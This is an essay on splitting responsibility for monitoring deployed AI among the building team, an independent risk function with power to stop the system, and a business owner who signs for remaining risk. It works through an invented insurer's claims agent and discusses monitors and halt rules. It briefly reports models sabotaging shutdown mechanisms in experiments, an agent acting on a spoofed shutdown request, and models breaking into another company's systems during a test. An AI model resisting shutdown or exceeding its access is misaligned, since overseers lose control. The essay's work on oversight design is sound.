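# Dividing responsibility for AI monitoring: who detects a problem, who may stop the system, and who accepts the remaining risk

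## The three duties and who can hold them

An organisation that runs an AI system has three duties after launch. It must monitor how the system behaves, because tests before release cannot cover everything that real users and data bring. It must give someone the power to switch the system off. And because safeguards never remove every risk, someone must decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. One way to divide these duties is for the engineers who built the system to monitor it, an independent risk or compliance group to have the power to switch it off, and the manager whose business uses it to decide whether to accept the remaining risk.

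No single standard prescribes this threefold division under that name, but its parts appear in several rules and practices. US bank supervisors named three roles related to a model in 2011 guidance. AI developers who sign the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI commit to allocating responsibility for serious risks. Much of the rest comes from industrial safety rules and the auditing profession.

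In spring 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US standards agency NIST, held three online workshops on monitoring AI systems after release. One participant asked, "If anything is found, who can act on it?" *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) lists this among the questions that the field has not yet addressed or does not agree on.

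Of the first two workshops, one was attended by 33 specialists from federal agencies and the other by 26 invited experts from universities, civil society and industry. The third brought 157 people from NIST's AI consortium into moderated breakout groups. These figures add up to 216, but the published total is "over 250". Staff took notes instead of recording the sessions, so the quotations are anonymous and only near-verbatim. Two reviewers then sorted the statements by theme, alongside excerpts from 87 papers. The questions of who should do the monitoring and who is responsible for remediating incidents each came up several times. One attendee found it unclear what the plan was after someone had detected an anomaly.

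This is a collection of worries, not a survey, so it does not show how many organisations lack an answer. Many of the participants were also thinking about how to divide work between the firm that makes a model, the firm that deploys it, outside evaluators and the end user. The threefold division covers only what a single organisation's own people may do, so it does not settle that question.

### The duties and the parties

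*Detection* means noticing, from logs, tests, outcomes or complaints, that a running AI system may be doing something it should not. Whoever detects a problem does not have to prove it, but needs enough evidence that someone should investigate or act.

*Stop-work authority* is the right to halt or restrict a system immediately, without permission from those who want it to run, such as the product manager. A group that can only recommend a halt does not have this authority. To restrict a system, the holder might cap the payments it can make, or send one type of case to human staff and let the system handle the rest.

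*Residual risk* is the risk that remains after all planned safeguards are in place. A *residual-risk sign-off* is a named person's recorded decision to accept that risk for a stated use and period. Naming the person lets others know whom to ask about the decision later. Stating the use helps prevent an approval for a system to answer questions from gradually being treated as approval for it to move money, and setting a period means the decision comes up for review.

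Two more terms connect the duties. A *trigger* is a condition written down in advance that obliges someone to act, for example by halting the system. Attendees at the NIST workshops called for something similar, "deviation thresholds" that would set off a correction or a review. A *restart* is the decision to let a halted system run again, made separately from the decision to stop it.

The *building team* consists of the engineers and researchers who built the system and usually run it. They are responsible for detecting problems because they have the logs and know how the system normally behaves. The *independent function* is a risk, safety or compliance group that does not report to the building team or the business owner. It has the authority to stop the system because it has no launch date to meet. The *business owner* is the manager who decides what the system is used for and answers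 for its results. This manager signs for the remaining risk because they claim the benefits that justify taking it.

### Holding one duty without the others

US rules for offshore oil and gas platforms divide the work of noticing a problem, stopping it, examining a risk and signing for that risk among different people. The rules appear in *Safety and Environmental Management Systems (SEMS)* in the eCFR, the government's online code of regulations.

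Auditors of offshore operators look for safety deficiencies, but their role does not let them shut down a platform over one. An accredited outside firm must audit each operator's safety programme within two years of its start and every three years after that, and the lead auditor must have no affiliation with the operator. After each audit, the operator has 60 days to send the findings and a plan for correcting the deficiencies to the regulator, the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement. For exploratory drilling in the Arctic, the regulator can order a shutdown if the operator's plan or progress is unsatisfactory.

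By contrast, everyone who works on the platform, including deckhands and contractors, may stop a job that creates an imminent danger of death, serious injury or significant environmental harm, and anyone told to stop must comply immediately. This power does not let a deckhand approve a job or restart one that was stopped. Only the person who holds "ultimate work authority", the final say over operations on the facility, may let the job resume, after determining that the danger is absent, and must document that decision in writing.

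Before a job begins, the crew's immediate supervisor works through its steps and hazards on site and signs the analysis. The person in charge of the facility must then approve and sign it. The rules do not require that person to have inspected the job, so the approval may depend entirely on the quality of the supervisor's analysis.

Giving all staff the right to stop work does less for an AI system than for an oil platform, unless someone reviews the system's overall results. Anyone standing next to a frayed cable can see it, but an AI system that wrongly refuses one customer in thirty may look fine to each employee.

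### The three lines model

Large companies already divide work on risk using the *three lines model*, which most risk managers will turn to first. Operating units own the risks of what they do, a second group oversees and challenges them, and internal audit checks both. A governing body, normally the board of directors, sits above all three. It delegates the running of the organisation to management and receives the auditors' reports directly. The best-known version of the model comes from the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), the profession's international body.

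The model's origins are obscure. Schuett (2023), in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*, traces the first explicit mentions to 2003 and the model's popularity to the financial crisis of 2007–2008, after which regulators began to recommend it. In a 2015 survey of internal audit professionals in 166 countries, 75% of those who knew the model said their organisation followed it. In 2021, the share was 88% among chief audit executives in Austria, Germany and Switzerland, and 96% among those in financial institutions.

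The IIA replaced its older position paper with a new text on 8 July 2026, according to its *Statements of Position*. *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model* (Mims, 2026) reports that the core structure survives. Marks, in *Is Risk Management a 2nd Line Function*, objects that the second line now covers any role that offers "specialized expertise, support, monitoring, and challenge", which would include the finance department, information security and arguably senior management. Marks also recalls that the IIA's leaders described the 2013 version as a way of explaining what internal auditors do, rather than a structure for companies to adopt. The complaint about vagueness is fair, and is a reason to define an independent function by whom it reports to rather than by the kind of help it gives.

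Schuett tries to fit the model to companies that develop AI. The first line consists of research leads and the managers of individual AI products, with an executive such as the chief technology officer or chief scientific officer holding ultimate responsibility. Schuett advises against splitting that responsibility between two executives because that can dilute it. The second line consists of the legal and compliance team and a risk management team under a chief risk officer. They draft policies, supply expertise the researchers lack, and question whether the safeguards work. The third line is internal audit, which reports to the board's audit committee. Most committee members work part-time and would otherwise depend on what the executives choose to tell them. In 2023 Schuett found no public sign that the big technology companies or the medium-sized research laboratories had adopted the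 model, though the big technology companies did have internal auditors.

Schuett mainly hopes the model would close gaps, such as a risk that two teams each believe the other is handling, but he found no high-quality study of whether it reduces risk. There is some research on internal audit alone, including a survey of 37 chief audit executives at multinational companies in Germany, which found that managers of audited units perceived a greater fall in risk than managers of units without an audit. The sample was small, and the survey measured perceptions of risk. Companies cannot easily run randomised trials on their own structure, and comparing companies is also difficult because each implements the model differently.

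Schuett also collects the standard criticisms of the model, and two of them apply fully to any division of AI monitoring. The first, as the scholars Davies and Zhivitskaya put it, is that "when there are several people in charge—no one really is". Giving each duty a single owner is meant to address this. The second, which is harder to address, is that risk staff may not realise they see only what the operating units choose to show them. An independent function in that position can halt a system only for the faults that the engineers report.

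### Where the threefold division differs

Schuett places researchers and product managers together in the first line. The threefold division instead separates the people who build and run the system from the manager who wants its results, because a manager with both roles would receive warnings about their own product from their own subordinates.

The bigger change is giving a risk group the power to stop a system. In the three lines model, risk specialists advise, monitor and challenge, but operating managers remain responsible for managing risk. Schuett uses decision power as a test of where a team belongs. A legal team that only writes opinions is in the second line, while one responsible for ensuring compliance can belong to the first. By that test, a risk group that can halt a system on its own authority is no longer purely second-line. One could object that the group has started to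 manage the system it is supposed to question. That objection has some weight, but it would be stronger if the group also decided whether to restart the system and accepted the remaining risk.

The group is also not independent in an auditor's sense. The IIA regards second-line staff as "never fully independent from management", whatever their reporting lines, because they take part in management's decisions. "Independent function" means only that the group doesn't report to the team building the system or to the business owner.

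Internal audit checks the people who hold the three duties but holds none itself. It tests whether the engineers' alerts catch real faults, whether anyone halts the system when a trigger requires it, and whether the sign-offs exist and are still in date. Under the profession's rules, internal auditors stay independent by taking no management decisions. They also must not give assurance on activities they are, or recently were, responsible for, so an audit team that halted an AI system could not afterwards judge whether the halt was right.

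| Party | Place in the three lines model | Duty in the threefold division |
|---|---|---|
| Building team | First line | Detection |
| Business owner | First line | Residual-risk sign-off |
| Independent function | Second line, but with a power to act | Stop-work authority |
| Internal audit | Third line | None; checks the other parties |

### An invented insurer

A hypothetical insurance company uses an AI agent to read, decide and pay 10,000 claims a day. The engineers who built the agent also run it. A model-risk group under the chief risk officer is the independent function, the head of claims is the business owner, and internal audit reports to the board.

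If someone halts the agent for a day and nothing was wrong, the company loses 200,000 dollars, or 20 dollars a claim, on overtime for human claims handlers and on late payments. Now suppose the agent runs for a day with a systematic fault, in which an update has made it misread a clause in one type of policy and reject valid claims. That day costs 4 million dollars, twenty times as much as the mistaken halt, or 400 dollars a claim averaged over all the claims the agent handles.

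The two losses also fall on different people. A halt shows up in the claims department's figures within the week. Most of the 4 million falls on customers who do not get their money and on the firm as a whole, which has to reopen the cases and deal with the regulator months later. Meanwhile, the fault makes the department's figures look better, because refusing valid claims lowers the day's payouts. The head of claims may well mistake this for an improvement, and the earliest sign of the fault will probably be in the agent's logs, which only the engineers read.

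## Detection by the engineers who run the system

The insurer's building team uses software to monitor the 10,000 claims instead of watching them itself. The software logs each claim, computes a few figures from the log, and alerts an engineer when a figure crosses a threshold. The engineer investigates and records the result. A gap at an early step affects all the later ones, since no threshold can detect something that the log omits.

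### From the log to the alert

For each claim, the log should contain the policy and documents the agent received, the databases it consulted, and its decision, with the amount and the time. It should also identify the versions of the model and its written instructions. Without the version details, an engineer who sees refusals rise on Tuesday cannot connect them to an update on Monday night. If a claims handler later reverses the decision, the reversal belongs in the same record, because it may be the first evidence that the agent was wrong.

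Logs are hard to gather when the agent runs on one company's servers, fetches policies from a second system and pays through a third. Rao and colleagues list such fragmented logging as a barrier to monitoring. Attendees at the NIST workshops asked how to review logs without invading users' privacy. An insurer's log would hold medical and financial details, so the insurer has to limit who can read it and for how long.

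The engineers use the log to compute figures such as the share of claims refused, the average payment and the share of decisions that claims handlers reverse. They would most like to know the share of decisions that are wrong, but someone must first establish the right answer to each claim. Such answers are often late, costly or missing, according to research that Rao and colleagues cite. For example, the insurer may not learn that it refused a valid claim until the customer wins an appeal six months later.

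Claims handlers can fill part of this gap by rechecking a random sample of claims. If the agent wrongly refuses one claim in thirty, handlers who recheck 100 claims a day will find about three of these errors daily. But they would find an error that affects one claim in 10,000 only about once every hundred days.

A threshold also needs a baseline, a record of normal behaviour to compare with. The insurer's best baseline would come from a period when people checked the agent's decisions, since otherwise a fault already present would count as normal.

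The alert should go to a named engineer on duty, with a named deputy. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) propose a framework for human oversight and apply it to four fields, including hiring. When they wrote down who did what in the hiring case, they found a risk that responsibility would be lost between two officially appointed overseers. An alert sent to a shared mailbox carries the same risk.

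Finally, the team keeps the alert, the log entries behind it, the threshold in force at the time, and a note of who looked at the alert and what they concluded. It should keep these records for dismissed alerts too. If the fault later proves real, the notes will show whether an engineer misjudged the alert or never opened it.

### The population stability index

*Drift* is a change in a system's inputs or outputs compared with the baseline. Lenders have long measured it with the *population stability index*, to check whether today's loan applicants still resemble the people on whose records they built a credit score. To compute the index, an engineer sorts the cases into bins and compares each bin's share of the total now (the actual share) with its share in the baseline (the expected share):

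PSI = sum over bins of (actual share − expected share) × ln(actual share / expected share)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. Both factors are positive when a bin has grown and negative when it has shrunk, so their product is never negative, and growth in one bin cannot cancel shrinkage in another.

Suppose half the insurer's claims in the baseline period were for cars and half for homes, and this week the split is 70/30:

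- Cars: (0.70 − 0.50) × ln(0.70 / 0.50) = 0.20 × 0.336 ≈ 0.067
- Homes: (0.30 − 0.50) × ln(0.30 / 0.50) = −0.20 × −0.511 ≈ 0.102
- Total: about 0.17

By convention, analysts treat a value below 0.1 as stable, a value between 0.1 and 0.25 as a moderate shift to look into, and anything higher as a large shift. They would therefore look into the 0.17, though the cause may be a hailstorm that damaged a lot of cars. The index measures how much the mix has changed, not whether the agent handles the new mix badly.

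These cut-offs are conventions, not derived from the harm a given shift causes, and they are the same regardless of the number of cases. With ten bins and 100 cases, chance alone produces an average value of about 0.09.

When there are many cases, the cut-offs can be far too lax. Suppose the agent handles 10,000 claims a day and normally refuses 10% of them. After an update, it also wrongly refuses one customer in thirty, which raises the refusal rate to 13.3%. With two bins, paid and refused, the index is about 0.01, a tenth of the lower cut-off, even though about 333 customers a day lose money they are owed. Engineers who simply counted refusals would notice the fault on the first day, because chance normally moves the daily count by only about 30.

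Splitting the data also helps. If all the wrong refusals fall on one type of policy that makes up a tenth of claims, the refusal rate for that type rises from 10% to 43%, and its index is 0.64. The engineers' choice of what to count and how finely to divide it can therefore matter more than their choice of cut-off.

One workshop attendee noted that correcting the agent's mistakes also makes drift harder to detect. Once human staff take over the difficult claims, the agent handles only the easy ones, so its figures improve even though it is no better at handling claims.

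### What engineers see and what they miss

The engineers can also investigate fastest, because they have the logs and know the system. They can open the record of a single claim and rerun that claim on last week's version to see whether an update caused the fault. A compliance officer would have to ask them to do this. A systematic fault costs the insurer 4 million dollars a day, so if the agent works around the clock, each hour of waiting costs about 167,000 dollars.

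But engineers see only some of what can go wrong. Rao and colleagues sort monitoring into six categories, and at the insurer the first sign of trouble in each would reach different people:

| Category | Question | Example at the insurer | Who would probably notice first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | Refusals jump after an update | Building team |
| Operational | Is the service consistent? | The agent stalls for an hour | Building team |
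| Human factors | Is the output good and clear to people? | Customers cannot understand refusal letters | Complaints staff |
| Security | Is the system safe from attack and misuse? | A fraud ring submits forged invoices | Building team or fraud investigators |
| Compliance | Does the system follow laws and rules? | The agent refuses claims on a ground the law forbids | Legal or compliance staff |
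| Large-scale impacts | Does the system do people good overall? | Families in one region give up on insurance | Perhaps nobody at the company |

Complaints go to the call centre, and many unhappy customers never complain. Some users may not know that they can report a problem. Workshop attendees expected most users to ignore pop-up surveys and the responses to come mainly from dissatisfied users.

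Engineers can miss a legal breach even when the log records it. They may see that the agent refused a claim because of the customer's postcode, but not know that a new rule prohibits this. Some harm appears only after months, or is spread so thinly over thousands of people that no single case looks alarming.

The workshop attendees also mentioned the "streetlight effect", the habit of searching where data are easy to get. The team that builds a system tends to search its own logs. The insurer can widen the search with little extra work by having complaints staff enter the claim number with every complaint, so that engineers can match complaints to decisions. Gaube and colleagues would also give compliance staff their own monitoring role. In one of their examples, a hospital compliance officer orders a model to be retrained in response to patients' reports, while developers watch for drift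 over many cases.

AI models can recover some of the missing signals. On its alignment blog, OpenAI describes a method in which a model looks for signs in users' reactions that an answer did not help them, even when the users had not noticed a problem. This method suits a chatbot better than a claims agent, whose customers may receive one letter and never reply.

### Fifty false alerts a day

Rare errors create a different difficulty. Suppose the agent seriously mishandles one claim in 10,000, for example by paying a large sum to the wrong person. The engineers install a monitor that checks every claim, catches 90% of these errors, and wrongly flags 0.5% of all other claims. On an average day:

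- Genuine alerts: 1 × 0.90 = 0.9
- False alerts: 9,999 × 0.005 ≈ 50
- Share of alerts that are right: 0.9 / 50.9 ≈ 1.8%

The monitor is fairly accurate, but about 98 of every 100 alerts are false because there are 9,999 sound claims for every bad one. Statisticians call this the base-rate problem.

At ten minutes each, the alerts take more than eight hours a day to review. This is a full-time job, and the person doing it finds nine errors every ten days. That person will be tempted to dismiss the next alert as quickly as the last fifty. Gaube and colleagues point out that people are bad at monitoring passively for long stretches, and that productivity targets can reward them for accepting an AI system's output quickly.

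One response is to add a second, slower check before a person sees any alerts. If it keeps 90% of the genuine alerts and discards 95% of the false ones, about three alerts a day remain and one in four is right. However, the two checks together catch only 81% of the errors. These figures assume that the two checks make their mistakes on different claims. If both wrongly flag the same claims, the second check won't remove those false alerts.

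The engineers can also rank alerts by what is at stake and review a flagged 80,000-dollar payment before an 80-dollar one. The insurer can hold the large payment until someone reviews it, which costs far less than halting the agent.

Engineers can detect a system-wide problem from the number of alerts. On a normal day there are about 51, and chance moves that number by about seven. If an update causes 333 wrong refusals and the monitor flags 90% of them, the number jumps to about 350. Engineers therefore have reason to check the claim behind any single alert, and to suspect the whole system if the number of alerts suddenly rises. How large a rise justifies a halt depends on the consequences of halting.

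### AI models as monitors

AI developers have so many cases to review that in 2026 they use AI models for much of the first reading. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic uses its model Claude to look for misuse in Claude's own conversations. After each response, the system adds a short instruction to assess the conversation. The assessment covers whether the request may be harmful, what kind of harm it involves and whether Claude refused. It also includes a priority score for human review and a one-sentence explanation.

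Anthropic's method takes little time or computation because the model has already processed the conversation and needs to write only a few more words. On Claude Fable 5, it flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labeled potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%. Since June 2026, it has uncovered large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had missed.

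The 78% measures agreement with another AI classifier, so it does not account for harmful conversations that both missed. A 1% false-flag rate produces 10,000 false flags per million harmless conversations, which is why the priority score matters. Self-assessment has a further drawback for the insurer, because a claims agent that misreads a policy clause when deciding a claim may well misread it again when reviewing the decision. Zhang and colleagues use self-assessment as one layer among several.

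Other monitors look for misbehaviour by the model itself, which matters most when an agent works alone for hours or days. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes one that the company built after unwanted behaviour led it to pause internal access to a long-running model. The monitor reviews the whole run, because steps that each look acceptable can together lead to a result nobody would approve. It can pause the session and alert the user, who may let the work continue if the alarm was false.

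OpenAI tested the monitor and the other new safeguards by replaying a small set of tasks in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions than before, and the company judged all the missed ones to be low in severity. The test was imperfect because the model did not necessarily repeat its earlier behaviour. OpenAI deliberately made the first version cautious and has since tuned it to interrupt people less often.

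OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists the layers of internal monitoring the company had in place by October 2026: activation probes (detectors that read a model's internal signals), an AI reviewer, an investigative agent, an automated investigation and a human response. Layers suit monitoring for rare problems, because a quick check can cover everything and pass only the flagged cases to slower checks.

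Speed also depends on whether the check comes before or after the action. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) deals separately with asynchronous monitoring, which examines records afterwards, and blocking interventions, such as classifiers that can prevent an action. A monitor that reads the insurer's log overnight can spend longer on each claim, but the insurer will have already paid the money by morning. A blocking check holds up every payment it examines, so the insurer might use it only for large ones.

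### What should leave the building team's hands

All these monitors share a weakness if the people who built the system also control them. One NIST workshop attendee asked, "How do we trust internal compliance monitoring when there are many compliance failures?" Even an honest engineer who is woken at night by false alarms has a good reason to want fewer alarms, and so does a manager who reports the number of alarms to the board. Taking detection away from the team that built the system would lose that team's speed and knowledge. The team can instead keep the daily work of detection and give up control over four parts of it.

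Thresholds are the most important of these. The engineers should propose them, because they know which figures are noisy, but the independent function should approve them and any later change. The same applies to the baseline. If the share of car claims rises gradually from 50% to 70% over ten weeks and the engineers reset the baseline every week, the weekly index never exceeds 0.002, although it would reach 0.17 against the original baseline.

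Outside approval matters even more where a company uses its monitors as evidence that a system is safe. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists monitoring during training and deployment as one of three ways to measure whether models behave as intended, along with fixed tests and adversarial audits. Anyone who can loosen a monitor's threshold can improve its results without improving the model. Workshop attendees raised this danger as Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people are under pressure to meet it.

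Requiring outside approval causes delay. When the insurer launches a new type of policy, the mix of claims shifts, and the old thresholds may raise alarms every day until someone approves new ones. The independent function also needs someone who understands the figures, and attendees said such experts are hard to hire. A workable compromise is to let engineers tighten a threshold on their own and silence a faulty alarm for a day, with a record of who did it.

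The independent function also needs a copy of the log that the building team cannot edit. Otherwise an engineer could remove an embarrassing entry, or a routine clean-up could delete the evidence. Storing the copy is cheap, since a year's log comes to about 18 terabytes if each claim takes up five megabytes. Privacy is a bigger concern, because the company must protect a second store of sensitive records and the law may require it to delete some of them. Someone outside the building team must therefore be able to delete entries, and must record each deletion.

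Even a perfect copy of the log contains only what the system recorded. The independent function can check for gaps by comparing the log with a record the engineers do not control, such as the bank's list of payments. If the bank made 9,000 payments and the log contains 8,700, the log is missing at least 300.

Planted test cases show how well the monitor works. The independent function adds invented claims with wrong decisions to the stream the monitor checks, without telling the engineers which ones they are, and counts how many raise an alert. Real errors are too rare for this. At one a day, the insurer would need more than three months to collect 100, and it would never learn of some that the monitor missed. With 100 planted cases and a catch rate of 90%, the margin of error is about six percentage points.

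If the monitor flags 90 of the 100 and each takes ten minutes to review, the exercise takes 15 hours of the reviewers' time. Someone must also make sure that no invented claim leads to a real payment or distorts the company's statistics. The result holds only for the kinds of error that the testers thought of. OpenAI tests its monitoring with recorded incidents and simulated attacks, and also audits current internal traffic, which can reveal problems that nobody thought to plant. Outsiders can also do some of this checking. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes figures on how well the company oversees its AI agents, and sets out a plan for embedded outside evaluators to monitor them.

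Serious alerts should also go directly to the independent risk group at the same time as to the engineers. This addresses the complaint that risk staff see only what operating units choose to show them. Sending all 51 alerts a day would overwhelm the risk group, so the insurer might send it only the three or so that remain after the second check, plus the daily total. Even then, two groups spend time on the same alert, and the risk group will sometimes ask about a problem before the engineers have had time to understand it. Each group may also assume that the other is investigating, so every alert should name the engineer responsible for investigating it.

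## The authority to stop a running system

When a serious alert reaches the insurer's risk group, the group must decide whether to stop the agent and how much of it to stop. It can slow the agent, remove one of its functions, return it to an earlier version or halt it completely. The engineers have to prepare each option in advance, and each can itself cause harm.

### From slowing to a full halt

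The insurer can slow the agent by capping the number of claims it handles per hour, or by holding its payments and refusal letters for a day. Either measure needs little more than a queue that the agent cannot change. Under a cap, claims pile up and any fault continues at the lower rate. At a tenth of normal speed, the loss of $4 million a day falls to about $400,000. A hold lets staff withdraw a wrong decision before the customer receives it, but everyone with a valid claim waits a day longer for their money.

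The insurer can also restrict the agent, for example by letting it recommend payments but not make them, or by sending one type of policy to human claims handlers. This works only if the engineers have already separated the functions, for example by giving payments their own password and sorting claims by policy type. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) describes a case where such separation was not possible. In June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. By contrast, when Tesla recalled two million cars over their Autosteer feature in 2023, a software update added restrictions and driver alerts, and the cars stayed on the road. A restriction does harm by moving work elsewhere. If the policy type sent to human handlers makes up a tenth of claims, they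 suddenly have 1,000 more to decide each day, and they also make mistakes when hurried.

Returning to an earlier version is attractive when a fault appears just after an update. The engineers need a stored copy of the old model and its written instructions, and must know that both still work with the current databases. The old version lacks every correction made since, possibly including a security fix. Returning to it also will not fix a fault that came from elsewhere, such as a change in the policy database.

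A full halt should cut off the agent's access instead of asking the agent to stop. A model cannot send a payment by itself; it produces a request, which ordinary software with the account details carries out. Someone can stop that software by revoking a password or closing a connection, whatever the model writes. Perez cites experiments in which some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of runs to finish a task, despite explicit instructions to allow the shutdown. The researchers designed those situations to provoke resistance, so the figure is weak evidence of how often models resist in ordinary use. Perez also describes an overly obedient agent that shut itself down and deleted its files because a stranger had changed their display name to match the owner's. A stop command therefore needs a check on who is giving it.

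Stopping a system abruptly can be dangerous. Chemical plant operators must follow a set shutdown order because a sudden stop can cause a runaway reaction or a toxic release. Machinery standards distinguish between cutting power immediately and cutting it after a controlled stop. The insurer faces a milder version of this problem. If the agent stops halfway through a claim, the records may show a payment that the bank never received, or a payment scheduled earlier may still go out. In a controlled stop, the agent would finish the current claim and cancel any scheduled payments before losing access.

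A system must also stay safe after it is halted. In July 2013, a train carrying crude oil was parked on a slope above the Canadian town of Lac-Mégantic, held partly by air brakes that needed a running locomotive. After a fire in the locomotive, firefighters shut it down, as railway instructions directed. The brakes gradually lost air pressure, and the train rolled into the town, killing 47 people. Before halting its agent, the insurer should know what depends on it. If another program treats an unanswered claim as a refused one, halting the agent will cause valid claims to be refused.

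### When a halt is worth its cost

Let p be the probability that the fault is real, H the harm from letting a faulty system run, and C the cost of halting a sound one. If the risk group halts the agent, it wastes C only when there is no fault, so the expected loss is (1 − p) × C. If it lets the agent run, the expected loss is p × H. It should halt when

p × H > (1 − p) × C

Moving the terms with p to one side gives p × (C + H) > C, and therefore

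p > C / (C + H)

For the insurer, C is 200,000 dollars and H is 4 million, so the threshold is 200,000 / 4,200,000, or about 4.8%. The risk group should halt the agent for the day even if it thinks there is a 90% chance that nothing is wrong.

A good alarm can easily push the probability above this threshold. Suppose the agent develops a systematic fault on one day in 200, and an alarm sounds on 90% of the faulty days and 2% of the sound ones. When it sounds, the probability of a fault is:

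(0.005 × 0.90) / (0.005 × 0.90 + 0.995 × 0.02) ≈ 18%

If the group halts the agent every time, it will make about nine halts a year, about seven of them needless. The needless halts would cost 1.4 million dollars, while the faults behind the others would have cost about 6.6 million if each had run for a day. Most halts will therefore be needless even when the risk group follows the rule correctly, and the head of claims will probably remember the needless ones.

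Milder stops have lower thresholds. If the evidence points to one type of policy that makes up a tenth of claims, sending only those claims to human staff costs about 20,000 dollars a day. The threshold falls to 20,000 / 4,020,000, or 0.5%. But the restriction prevents nothing if the fault lies in another type of policy.

A short pause also makes sense while someone investigates. If costs grow evenly over the day, halting needlessly for half an hour costs about 4,200 dollars, and running with a fault for half an hour costs about 83,000. The ratio is the same as for a full day, so the threshold is too. But few customers would notice a half-hour delay, so a short pause probably costs less than 4,200 dollars, and the threshold for it should be even lower.

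The formula rests on several assumptions:

- The halt prevents all of H. If wrong payments are already on their way to the bank, only the part that the halt can still prevent belongs in the calculation.
- The halt costs nothing extra when the fault is real. The insurer would in fact pay its staff overtime in that case too. If that costs the same 200,000 dollars, the net benefit of halting is 3.8 million and the threshold is exactly 5%.
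- One large loss is no worse than many small ones with the same total. A company that a single bad day could bankrupt should halt sooner.
- The person deciding counts every loss to the company and its customers, since someone who bears only some of the costs would arrive at a different threshold.

The hardest assumption to meet is that someone can estimate H and C. An insurer can work from its payouts and overtime bills, but a developer whose model might break into another company's computers has no comparable record of past losses. Even a rough range can help. If the insurer knows only that a day's fault would cost between 1 million and 10 million dollars, the threshold lies between 2% and 17%. An alarm that indicates an 18% chance of a fault justifies a halt wherever the threshold falls in that range, but one that indicates a 5% chance may or may not.

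### Three ways to trigger a halt

An organisation can let a person decide in each case whether to stop the system, set conditions under which someone must stop it, or stop it by default unless someone clears the alert in time.

A person who decides each case can use knowledge that no rule contains, such as the fact that a hailstorm caused a rise in car insurance claims. But that person can also wrongly accept a familiar explanation. In 2014, alarms at a DuPont chemical plant in La Porte, Texas, showed high pressure in the equipment. Staff attributed it to a common, long-standing problem with condensed liquid in the pipes. The pressure was actually caused by a toxic chemical, and its release killed four workers.

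A trigger lets the organization decide when to halt a system before a problem arises. For example, if an insurer's agent normally refuses about 1,000 claims a day, and chance moves that number by about 30, the insurer might require a halt whenever refusals exceed 1,150 in a day. The person on duty then doesn't have to calculate probabilities in the middle of the night or argue with the head of claims.

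Airline pilots work under such a rule, but they rarely follow it. An approach is unstable if the aircraft is not properly set up for landing by a certain height, for instance because it is too fast. Company policy then requires a *go-around*, in which the pilots break off the landing, climb and try again. *Go-Around Decision-Making and Execution Project* (Blajev and Curtis, 2017) reports that pilots do this in only about 3% of unstable approaches. Surveys of pilots and airline managers suggested that this is because pilots find the criteria unrealistic and underestimate the danger, and because managers pay little attention to whether anyone follows the policy.

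The pilots had some reason to criticize the criteria, since Blajev and Curtis concluded that the existing guidelines may encourage go-arounds when the risk of landing is very low. Going around is also risky. Pilots reported that one in ten go-arounds had a potentially hazardous outcome, such as exceeding the aircraft's limits. Blajev and Curtis therefore recommend going around only when continuing is the greater risk, which is the same comparison as in the threshold formula. They also want airlines to set targets for compliance, follow up every unstable landing without punishing the crew, and install automatic alerts where they can. For the insurer, this means that staff will lose respect for a trigger that often fires for no good reason, and that someone should review every case in which the trigger fired and nobody halted the agent.

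Making a halt the default puts the burden of proof on whoever wants the system to keep running. OpenAI adopted such a rule after its models broke into another company's systems during a test. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that automated alerts page researchers and security engineers. For the most severe alerts, responders are expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

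The 30-minute limit for pausing an activity starts only once staff have been alerted. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), the monitoring tools are meant to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying, so up to an hour could pass between detection and the pause. The rule also still depends on people, because nothing pauses if nobody answers the page. OpenAI says its end goal is fully autonomous shutdown for severe problems.

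Railways used a similar default more than a century ago. When a train broke down, its guard walked back along the line and clipped small explosive charges to the rail to warn the next train. A driver who set one off had to stop and then proceed cautiously. Under the Metropolitan Railway's 1898 rules, which Perez quotes, the driver had to treat the absence of a further signal as a danger signal. Many chemical plants apply the same principle today, so a loss of power or signal moves the process towards a safe state.

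| Design | If nobody responds | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A person decides each case | The system keeps running | The person may misread the alarm or hesitate |
| A trigger obliges a person to halt | The system keeps running, in breach of the rule | People ignore criteria they find unrealistic |
| People must halt unless they clear the alert in time | The system keeps running, in breach of the rule | An hour or more may pass, and responders may clear a real alert in haste |
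| The system halts itself unless someone clears the alert in time | The system halts | False alerts cause needless halts |

An automatic halt gives the strongest protection, but the insurer can afford it only if severe alerts are rare. Suppose there are 100 a year, two of them real, and the agent halts unless engineers clear the alert within 30 minutes. If they clear nine in ten of the false alerts in time, the agent halts needlessly about ten times a year. At four hours each, those halts cost about 330,000 dollars, far less than a fault that lasts one day. With 50 false alerts a day, the agent would be halted almost constantly. The insurer could therefore keep automatic halts for a few severe alerts and let the risk group decide whether to halt the agent for the others. Whoever clears a severe alert should record the evidence, because engineers who only have to click within 30 minutes will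 do so without investigating.

### Why people do not use the right to stop

Industrial companies have long given people the power to stop work, and have found that they seldom use it. One reason is limited legal protection. Safety+Health's *Stop-work authority* explains that US workers are protected against reprisals when they refuse dangerous work of their own, but do not have the same protection when they stop somebody else's. Halting an AI system nearly always means stopping somebody else's work, so the insurer's own policy has to provide that protection. It must cover unnecessary halts too, because most halts under the threshold rule will turn out to be unnecessary.

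Under Ontario's procedure, a worker who still has reasonable grounds to think a job is unsafe can continue to refuse it until a government inspector investigates and decides. According to the Ontario Ministry of Labour's *Right to refuse or to stop work*, the employer may meanwhile offer the job to someone else, but must tell that person about the refusal in front of a witness, such as a worker representative. Similarly, a manager at the insurer who asks a second engineer to clear an alert should have to tell them that the first engineer refused.

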